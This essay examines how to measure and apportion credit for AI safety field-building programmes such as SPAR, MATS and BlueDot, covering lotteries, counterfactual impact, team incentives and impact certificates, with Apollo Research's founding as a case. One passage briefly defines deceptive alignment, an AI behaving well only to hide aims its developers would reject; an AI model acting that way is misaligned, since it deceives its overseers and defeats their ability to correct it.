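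Before the draw, Kairos should publish its definition of a job in AI safety, the date it will check who has one, and how it will analyse the results. Someone who doesn't know who won the draw should classify the jobs. Paying all 700 people $50 to complete a survey would cost $35,000, less than a thousandth of Kairos's latest grant. Kairos's candidate database, Talent Commons, could make these people easier to track.

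The analysis should keep everyone in their original coin-toss group, even if a loser later finds a similar programme. Otherwise the most determined losers would disappear from the comparison. If a fifth of the losers got equivalent help elsewhere, a true effect of 10 points would look like 8, and the study would need about 560 people in each group. A commenter on the audit suggested giving losers a certificate saying they had met the standard. This would be kind, but it might also help them get jobs, which would hide part of the programme's effect.

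SPAR may place far fewer than 30% of its participants, since Kairos found only about 80 people in core AI safety jobs from all its programmes. If 5% of applicants who lost the lottery and 10% of those who won got such jobs, 350 people per group would be slightly too few to detect the difference reliably, and Kairos would have to run the lottery for two rounds. Kairos should first estimate the placement rate from past applicants. An underpowered study could easily miss a real effect, and hurried readers might conclude that SPAR doesn't work.

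Competition for jobs could also distort the result. If the 700 people in the lottery competed only with one another for 210 posts, then without SPAR each group would get 105, or 30%. If SPAR helped the winners take 35 posts from the losers, 40% of winners and 20% of losers would have jobs, a difference of 20 points, but the field would have gained nobody. In reality they would also compete with thousands of other people, so much of the displacement would happen outside the study, where a lottery can't detect it. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else reached the final stage, and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. 80,000 Hours has done part of this, reporting 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

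Kidd opposes a lottery at MATS. MATS mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and he thinks that with perhaps only a few years until AI reaches human level, wasting a leading mentor's time on a weaker fellow could do serious harm. The most important results would also take six to eighteen months to appear after a round. Tossing a coin only between candidates whom a mentor rates equally would address the concern about mentors' time but not the delay. If SPAR held its lottery in early 2027, the results would arrive in the second half of 2028. Thomas-Walters replies that her study of past applicants would require no change to admissions, and Kairos could begin one immediately.

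A lottery also requires more qualified applicants than places. ML4Good says it sometimes sets a minimum standard and admits everyone who meets it, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions fellowships that leave places empty. Rejecting qualified applicants at random would be hard to defend when there is room for them.

A lottery could not settle the argument about BlueDot. If its courses raised the share of people who join the field from 13.0% to 14.3%, as the assumption of 10% implies, detecting the effect would take about 11,000 people in each group, and BlueDot has reached only 7,000 people since 2021. Cheap introductory courses may therefore be well worth funding even though their effect is too small to measure.

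### Speed, quality and exceptional people

Kidd says the main purpose of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. A study that measures outcomes only once can miss this effect or misread it. If MATS got every fellow into a job six months sooner, a check after three years might find no difference between fellows and the comparison group. A check after six months would find a big difference, but evaluators could mistake earlier starts for extra careers. Recording the date of each person's first job would separate the two, though only if the study continued long enough to include people who started later. The distinction matters because, in the earlier model, an extra career was worth eight or nine times as much as a six-month head start.

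Quality is harder to measure than speed. Citations show which papers other researchers use, but they don't measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI. Kidd points out that experts still disagree about whether training models on human feedback, one of the field's best-known techniques, has made AI safer, so they are unlikely to agree on the value of one fellow's first paper. Evaluators could ask a panel to judge work without knowing who had attended a programme, but the results would depend on the panel's opinion of what matters.

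Some effects also take too long for a study to capture. A fellow may work at a company for three years before founding a safety organisation, or persuade a colleague to join the field long after the study has ended. One commenter on the audit noted that evaluators in global health sometimes follow people for three to five years. For anyone who expects AI to transform the world sooner than that, the results would come too late to guide many decisions.

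A few people may account for most of a programme's value. An ML4Good staff member guesses that the best three participants in a group of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and says the programme exists mainly for them. A study of near misses would exclude those three, and so would a lottery that guaranteed places to mentors' first choices. Thomas-Walters replies that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may do more for people near the cutoff. That is plausible for getting a first job, but less plausible for starting an organisation, which can depend on meeting the right mentor or co-founder.

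Including the best applicants in the lottery would help only if the study were very large. Suppose one person in sixty does exceptional work without a programme and one in forty does with it, an increase of half. With 350 people in each group, the organisers would expect about six exceptional people among the lottery's losers and nine among its winners, a difference that could easily be luck. To detect an effect of this size reliably, they would need about 4,600 people in each group.

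## Crediting individual field-builders

Suppose SPAR ran the lottery and found that one round had put 35 more people into AI safety jobs. A funder would know what the programme had achieved, but not how much each employee had contributed. One employee might have found the mentors, another sorted the applications and a third supported the projects. If losing any one of them would have stopped the round, each made a difference of 35 people. If the first two could have covered for the third, she made almost no difference. Dividing 35 by three gives about twelve each, which is wrong in both cases.

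Staff also inherit other people's work. Kairos took over SPAR and has since made it five times as large, so Kairos added only the growth that the earlier organisers would not have managed. Somebody who joins the team next year will start with SPAR's mentors, reputation and thousands of applicants, so a good year for SPAR would be weak evidence of what she contributed.

### How Apollo Research came about

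Marius Hobbhahn told Asya Bergal how he came to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines smarter than people. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for safety research on the side. He paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only to hide aims its developers would reject. He also concluded that nobody was building tests for it.

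Hobbhahn says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". The programme gave him time to develop a research plan and run experiments, and he found some of his first colleagues there. His mentor, Evan Hubinger, supported the idea of a new organisation. Several people he talked to in the Bay Area also supported it and thought he should try even if there was a good chance of failure.

Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues launched Apollo Research on 30 May 2023 with a team of eight and some starter funding, but expected it to be $1.4 million short in its first year (*Announcing Apollo Research*, 2023). Rethink Priorities, an established research nonprofit, was its fiscal sponsor, which meant holding the new group's money and providing the legal entity under which it operated. In June, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for start-up costs, slightly more than the expected shortfall (*Apollo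 Research*, 2023).

| Who could claim Apollo | On what ground | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and the starting team | They planned it and did the work | Others might have filled the same gap later |
| Whoever gave him the book | Introduced him to the subject in 2015 | He could have come across it another way |
| People he knew who took AI safety seriously | He looked up to them, and they nudged him towards it | Several people had the same influence |
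| Long-Term Future Fund | Removed his worries about money and a stable career | He had been preparing for this work for years |
| MATS | Gave him time, a research plan and colleagues | He might have started something similar later |
| Hubinger | Mentored him and backed the idea | Other people gave the same advice |
| People in the Bay Area | Told him to try | Any one of them may have been unnecessary |
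| Open Philanthropy and other donors | Paid for the first year | Another donor might have paid |
| Rethink Priorities | Provided a legal home | Another sponsor could have done so |

MATS has the best claim to credit of any programme in the table, because Apollo's founder, Hobbhahn, says it was necessary. How strong that claim is depends on how narrowly the result is defined. Without MATS, Apollo could easily not have existed as it was in May 2023, with that team and that plan. But Hobbhahn or someone else might still have started an organisation that tests models for deception a year or two later. MATS would then deserve credit for an earlier start and perhaps a better team, which is a lot, but less than credit for all of Apollo's work.

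Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, could claim credit for Apollo through two grants: its June grant to Apollo and the $2,047,268 it had recommended for the third MATS cohort, which was evidently Hobbhahn's. Their $3.6 million total is not the cost of creating Apollo, because the cohort trained other people too. The June grant also could not have caused Apollo to open in May unless the funder had promised the money beforehand.

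Hobbhahn names only Hubinger in his account, a researcher who mentored him. Somebody at MATS read Hobbhahn's application and matched him with Hubinger, and somebody else may have found the office where he met his colleagues. Even if a funder gave MATS all the credit for Apollo, which Hobbhahn founded, his account would not help the funder decide which of these employees deserved a pay rise.

### Who made MATS

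According to Bergal, Stanford students started MATS while studying full-time. Hubinger mentored every participant in its first trial, so he could also claim credit for Apollo twice. Ryan Kidd took part in that pilot and later joined the organising team. In October 2022, *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) invited applications for the winter cohort. Kidd and Christian Smith have led MATS since late 2022, and MATS now lists both as co-founders. Calling them co-founders is defensible because they helped turn a student project into an independent organisation, but it doesn't show that the project already existed.

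Kidd puts the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland first in his own list of influences. He helped organise it during his physics doctorate, and it introduced him to AI safety and gave him practice in running projects. Second is *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, which persuaded him to work on AI. Third is Icecone, a workshop in Berkeley that brought him over from Australia and introduced him to the experts and funders who later helped him expand MATS. He also lists his unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Applying made him read work that he says has influenced how he runs MATS, though few organisations would think to report a rejected candidate as an achievement.

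Kidd's student group therefore deserves some credit for Apollo, but the credit shrinks with each step back. Suppose the group raised the chance that Kidd would run MATS by 50 percentage points, and his running it raised the chance that Apollo would exist by 20 points. If the group affected Apollo only through Kidd, it raised Apollo's chance by 10 points (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). Someone who raised the group's own chance of existing by 30 points would have added 3 points to Apollo's. A few steps further back, the effect is so small that any estimate is no better than a guess. The group's total effect could still be large, since Kidd has influenced hundreds of careers, but nobody could work it out from Apollo alone.

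### A conversation in a hot tub

Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood Research, joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat the group held with its MIT counterpart, he talked to Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive. He then applied to MATS, spent the programme at Redwood, and took time off from Harvard to stay there. He told Bergal that the conversation was "probably counterfactual" for getting his job, and that without the student group he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do.

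An evaluator with perfect attendance records could see that Kaufman had been in the group, gone to the retreat and joined MATS, but she would have no record of what happened in the hot tub. She would probably give most of the credit to MATS, because it came last.

But the organisers held the retreat so that students would meet people like Shlegeris. If 30 students and five researchers attend, there are 150 possible pairs of a student and a researcher, and an organiser can reasonably expect one or two conversations to lead to something useful, without knowing which. She deserves credit for bringing them together. It is harder to say how much credit Shlegeris deserves for being friendly that evening, or the driver for getting him there.

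Records can mislead even when they include the important contact. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, had a call with 80,000 Hours as a student, and the adviser put him in touch with people in the field. He already knew some of them but hadn't had the initiative to approach them. A database would show several introductions, although for the people he already knew, the adviser helped by prompting him to get in touch.

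### The next-best hire

To measure one employee's impact, a funder has to compare her with whoever would have done the job in her place. If a fellowship adds 30 careers a year with her in charge and would add 27 under the runner-up, her impact in the job is three careers a year, not 30. Economists and effective altruists call this replaceability. If the runner-up takes another job and adds two more careers a year than the person she displaces there, the first appointment has added five a year in total.

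An employee is harder to replace when few other people could do the job. Suppose each applicant's value in the post is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With n applicants, the expected gap between the best and the second best is 100 ÷ (n + 1), which is about 17 with five applicants and about 3 with thirty. With only one applicant, the alternative is an empty post, so the gap is that applicant's full expected value of 50. Short shortlists for generalist jobs therefore matter a lot to someone deciding whether to leave research.

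The number of applicants matters less if ability is very unequal. If applicants' values follow an exponential distribution, in which most are modest and a few are outstanding, the expected gap between the top two doesn't shrink as more people apply. With an average value of 50, the expected gap is 50 whether there are five applicants or thirty. Employers who say their best candidate was far ahead of the next may therefore be right even about a job that attracts many applicants, although they also have a reason to think well of the person they chose.

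Kidd's case shows how a person can be easier to replace for one result than for a whole career. He and Smith took charge at about the time MATS was choosing Hobbhahn's cohort. Another organiser might well have admitted Hobbhahn, a promising doctoral student, and given him the same mentor, in which case Kidd made little difference to Apollo. He could still have made a very large difference to how many people MATS trained over the next three years. An evaluator who judged him by his most famous alumnus could therefore give him roughly the right amount of credit for the wrong achievement.

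### Why dividing the credit can reduce effort

Credit also affects how hard people work. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams whose members divide everything they produce among themselves. If members can see only the team's total output, and not one another's effort, they will work less hard than would be best for all of them. Border (2004) gives a complete proof in *Moral hazard in teams*.

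A team has n members. Each chooses an amount of effort, a, which adds a to the team's output and costs her a² ÷ 2, so every extra hour is more tiring than the last. They split the output equally:

her gain = (total effort of all n members) ÷ n − a² ÷ 2

Extra effort raises her share at a rate of 1/n and her cost at a rate of a, so she stops at a = 1/n. But it raises the team's output at a rate of 1, so the team would gain most if everyone continued to a = 1.

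| Members | Effort each one chooses | Output | Output if everyone chose 1 | Share of the possible net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 19% |

This team of ten produces no more than one person working alone. Unequal shares don't solve the problem, because giving one member a bigger share of each extra unit means giving the others less. Border explains that if output falls and nobody knows who slacked, each member's pay has to fall by enough to have deterred that member from slacking. For this team, the cuts would have to add up to ten times the lost output, which is impossible if the team always pays out exactly what it produces.

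The team can do better by leaving some of the output undistributed. In the example, it could promise each of the ten members 0.9 if output reaches 10, and nothing if it falls short. Full effort costs 0.5, so a member who expects the others to work gains 0.4 by working too. The remaining output of 1 goes to somebody outside the team. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* relates this to shareholders, who can be useful just by taking what is left over, even if they never check on anyone. Such a rule would be harsh for a fellowship, where one fellow's visa problem could cost the whole staff their bonus. It also gives a member no reason to work if she expects her colleagues to give up.

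Shared credit has much the same weakness when people depend on one another. Suppose a recruiter and a teacher are both necessary, and extra work by the teacher makes the joint result 10 units better. Her Shapley value rises by only 5, because the recruiter gets the other half. Her counterfactual impact rises by the full 10, which gives her the right incentive, but the recruiter's also rises by 10, so a funder who paid both in full would pay twice for the same improvement. If the two instead taught separate students and everyone could see the results, Shapley values would give each of them full credit for their own students, and neither would have too little incentive. In field-building, however, people's contributions often can't be separated.

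Praising one person for a result doesn't require praising another less. If the result depended on both a recruiter and a teacher, a funder can truthfully tell each of them so and write both a glowing reference. But jobs and grants are limited, so a reference that everybody gets soon loses its value.

Many field-builders also care about the result for its own sake. If a member of the ten-person team values her colleagues' shares half as much as her own, she chooses an effort of 0.55 instead of 0.1. Divided credit therefore reduces effort less among altruists than among people who care only about their own share, but 0.55 is still well short of 1.

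### How science credits supporting work

Scientists have argued about credit for helpers for much longer. *The Invisible Technician* (Shapin, 1989) examines Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century laboratory, where assistants built the apparatus, prepared the chemicals and carried out experiments now known as Boyle's. According to Science Musings (1990), Shapin traced the division between scientists and technicians to social class, and argued that scientists justified sole authorship by separating knowledge from skill and thought from labour. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008) added that Boyle counted as the author because he had the authority to make the claims.

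Many journals now print contributor statements, which list who designed a study, wrote the software, ran the experiments and raised the money. A widely used scheme called CRediT has fourteen such roles, including supervision and project administration. The statements record what each person did, so a later employer can judge that person's contribution without the team having to assign it a percentage.

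Field-builders could easily copy this. An annual report could record that one employee recruited eleven mentors, another redesigned the application test, and a third persuaded a wavering fellow to finish. These details would be more useful to an employer than a claim to credit for 12% of the alumni.

Contributor statements usually cover only people who are already authors, and many journals don't consider raising money or general administration enough for authorship. Some MATS research managers have become co-authors, but the person who booked their rooms has not. Careers also have no equivalent of a publication date, when everyone involved has to agree on a list of contributors. If MATS had written such a list for Hobbhahn at the end of his cohort, it would have left out the donors who funded Apollo a few months later.

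### Blame for the AI companies

If field-building gets credit for Apollo, it may also be partly responsible for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter on Bergal's essay argued that, loosely speaking, all three were founded as a result of efforts to interest people in the risks of AI. If so, the commenter thought, field-building had probably done much more harm than good, though it wasn't clear that these companies should count.

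Bergal replied that someone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risks. She thinks that without the movement the companies might have arrived somewhat later, but the world would have faced the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare usefully. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, which does field-building itself, also argued that anyone who counts the broad costs should count the broad benefits. He values having a group of people with a long public record of worrying about AI, whom others can now ask for ideas. He said this might outweigh the harm from speeding AI up, but he still found it "pretty plausible" that the overall effect had been bad.

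Their rule is sound, but it doesn't settle the total. It requires judging the movement's good and bad effects against the same imaginary world. A defender can't compare today's safety research with a world that never had the movement, and then compare today's AI companies with a world in which the movement existed and some other firm built the same models. The movement may still have made more difference to the research than to the companies. Investors want to own AI companies, so another founder would probably have come along eventually, whereas few people were eager to pay for tests of deception. This argument needs evidence about who would have stepped in. The same goes for the billions of dollars that Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged to charity, which should be counted if the company is.

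Funders should apply the rule to their own records. Open Philanthropy made a large early grant to OpenAI. If a start-up grant justifies claiming some of the credit for Apollo, it equally justifies accepting some of the responsibility for what OpenAI became.

The dispute matters much less for most individual field-builders. All three companies existed before MATS held its first round, so nobody's work at MATS helped to found them. A MATS employee can fairly be judged by where her own fellows go to work. She should count those who make AI more powerful as well as those who make it safer, and ask in both cases who would otherwise have taken the job.

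### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

It is fairer to judge a field-builder's decision by what they knew at the time than by its results. The person who gave Hobbhahn a book in 2015 could not have predicted that he would co-found Apollo Research. Someone else might have given the same book, for the same reasons, to a student who went on to speed up AI development. Judging by results would credit the first person and fault the second for the same decision.

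Holmström's informativeness principle, which dates from 1979, helps to decide which evidence to use. It holds that a piece of evidence is worth using only if it adds to what is already known about what the person did. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström illustrated the principle with burglary insurance. If locking the door affects whether a burglar gets in but not how much he steals, the customer should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should pay the rest of the loss, however large. Similarly, a careers adviser may influence whether someone enters AI safety but not whether that person turns out to be brilliant. Her employer should then give her no extra credit for a brilliant one. If part of her job is to spot exceptional people, their later success is some evidence of how well she did it, and it should count.

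The principle also supports comparing similar programmes to filter out luck. SPAR's applications more than doubled in six months, but Kairos reports that other organisations saw sharp increases too. A manager should therefore credit SPAR's publicity only with growth beyond that of similar programmes. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation. Field-builders who compete for placements may stop sending good candidates to one another, which would harm the field.

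Bonuses for placements would be worse. Holmström showed that when two tasks compete for someone's time, a strong reward for the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from the other. If the second task is essential and impossible to measure, it can be best to offer no bonus for either. The American bank Wells Fargo pushed its branch managers to sell more products, and some opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. An adviser who got a bonus for each person she placed in an AI safety job could push people into unsuitable posts, or into jobs at AI companies that are only nominally about safety. A fixed salary, with promotion based on a manager's close knowledge of her work, avoids this.

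Judging a field-builder's decisions requires understanding the options she had, and the people who understand them are often her friends or funders. Judges who know how a project turned out also find it hard to set that knowledge aside. Field-builders could reduce this problem by writing down, before each project, what they expect to happen and what they would do if they didn't take it on. A funder could then compare several years of these predictions with the results, and would learn much more from that than from one famous alumnus.

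Colleagues who can't separate their work can take credit as a team, which is honest and gives them less reason to argue. This works best in small teams whose members see what the others do, because Holmström's result depends on effort being hidden. In a team of three, everyone usually knows who did the extra work to keep a retreat on track. In a large organisation, crediting the whole staff could hide who does the best work and who does very little.

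### Paying afterwards

Retroactive funding rewards a project after its results are known. An impact certificate makes that reward tradable. A project's founders sell investors the right to claim its results early on, and a funder who likes the outcome buys that right from the investors later. Suppose a workshop costs $60,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to something that a funder would later buy for $1 million. An investor who doesn't mind risk would pay up to $100,000 for the certificate, so the organiser could hold the workshop without first convincing a grantmaker.

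This could help people like the Stanford students, who started something useful before they had a track record. Someone would still have to work out what the workshop caused. MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund could each sell a certificate for Apollo, and a funder who bought both at full price would pay for one organisation twice. If the funder insisted on a single certificate, the two sellers would have to agree on shares, and the staff of MATS would then have to divide theirs. As in Holmström's teams, each person would get only part of the value of any extra effort.

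Certificates also account poorly for harm, because their price can't fall below zero. A project with an even chance of doing 100 units of good or 100 units of harm has an expected value of zero, but its certificate would be worth 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, so investors would value it at 50. This is a serious defect for a field that may have helped to start the AI companies. Funders could refuse to buy certificates for projects that looked reckless at the start, even if they turned out well, but then funders would still have to judge the original decision.

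Prizes for work already done avoid some of these complications. A funder could give $20,000 to a student organiser whom former members of her group all mention, without having to estimate her share of the credit for their careers. The prize would reward people who hadn't expected money, but if it were awarded every year, others might start to count on it.

### What Talent Commons could track

Talent Commons, a database Kairos is piloting with several American field-building organisations, could supply some of the missing facts. It holds information about programme participants and job applicants who consent to share it. They can see and add to their full profiles, and can leave at any time. Kairos built the database mainly to help organisations find candidates, but hopes it will also be used to track the effects of programmes.

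Shared records would make double counting easy to see. If someone had been through BlueDot, SPAR and MATS, an evaluator could count one career and list three programmes beside it. Evaluators could also check the order of events, so that no programme took credit for a job someone already had. Records of rejected applicants would be even more valuable, because evaluators could use them as a comparison group. People who leave the database could bias the results, especially if those who give up on AI safety are the most likely to remove themselves.

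Kairos believes it is mainly responsible for a large fraction of the roughly 80 careers it has identified, partly because many of those people had been through only its programmes. This rules out a rival claim to credit from MATS or BlueDot, but it doesn't show that these people would have stayed out of AI safety without Kairos. They might have joined another programme instead, or taken a job on a friend's recommendation.

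A short interview would reveal more. Bergal learned about the hot tub because she asked Kaufman what had mattered most. Talent Commons could ask every new entrant, within a month of starting a job, to name up to five people who had helped, what each of them did, and what would probably have happened otherwise. Answers given that soon would rely less on memory, and they would sometimes name a programme manager whom no paper or annual report had mentioned. Helpful people might start asking to be named, so the answers should go to an evaluator rather than a public league table. Someone outside Kairos should analyse them, because its own programmes would be among those under review.
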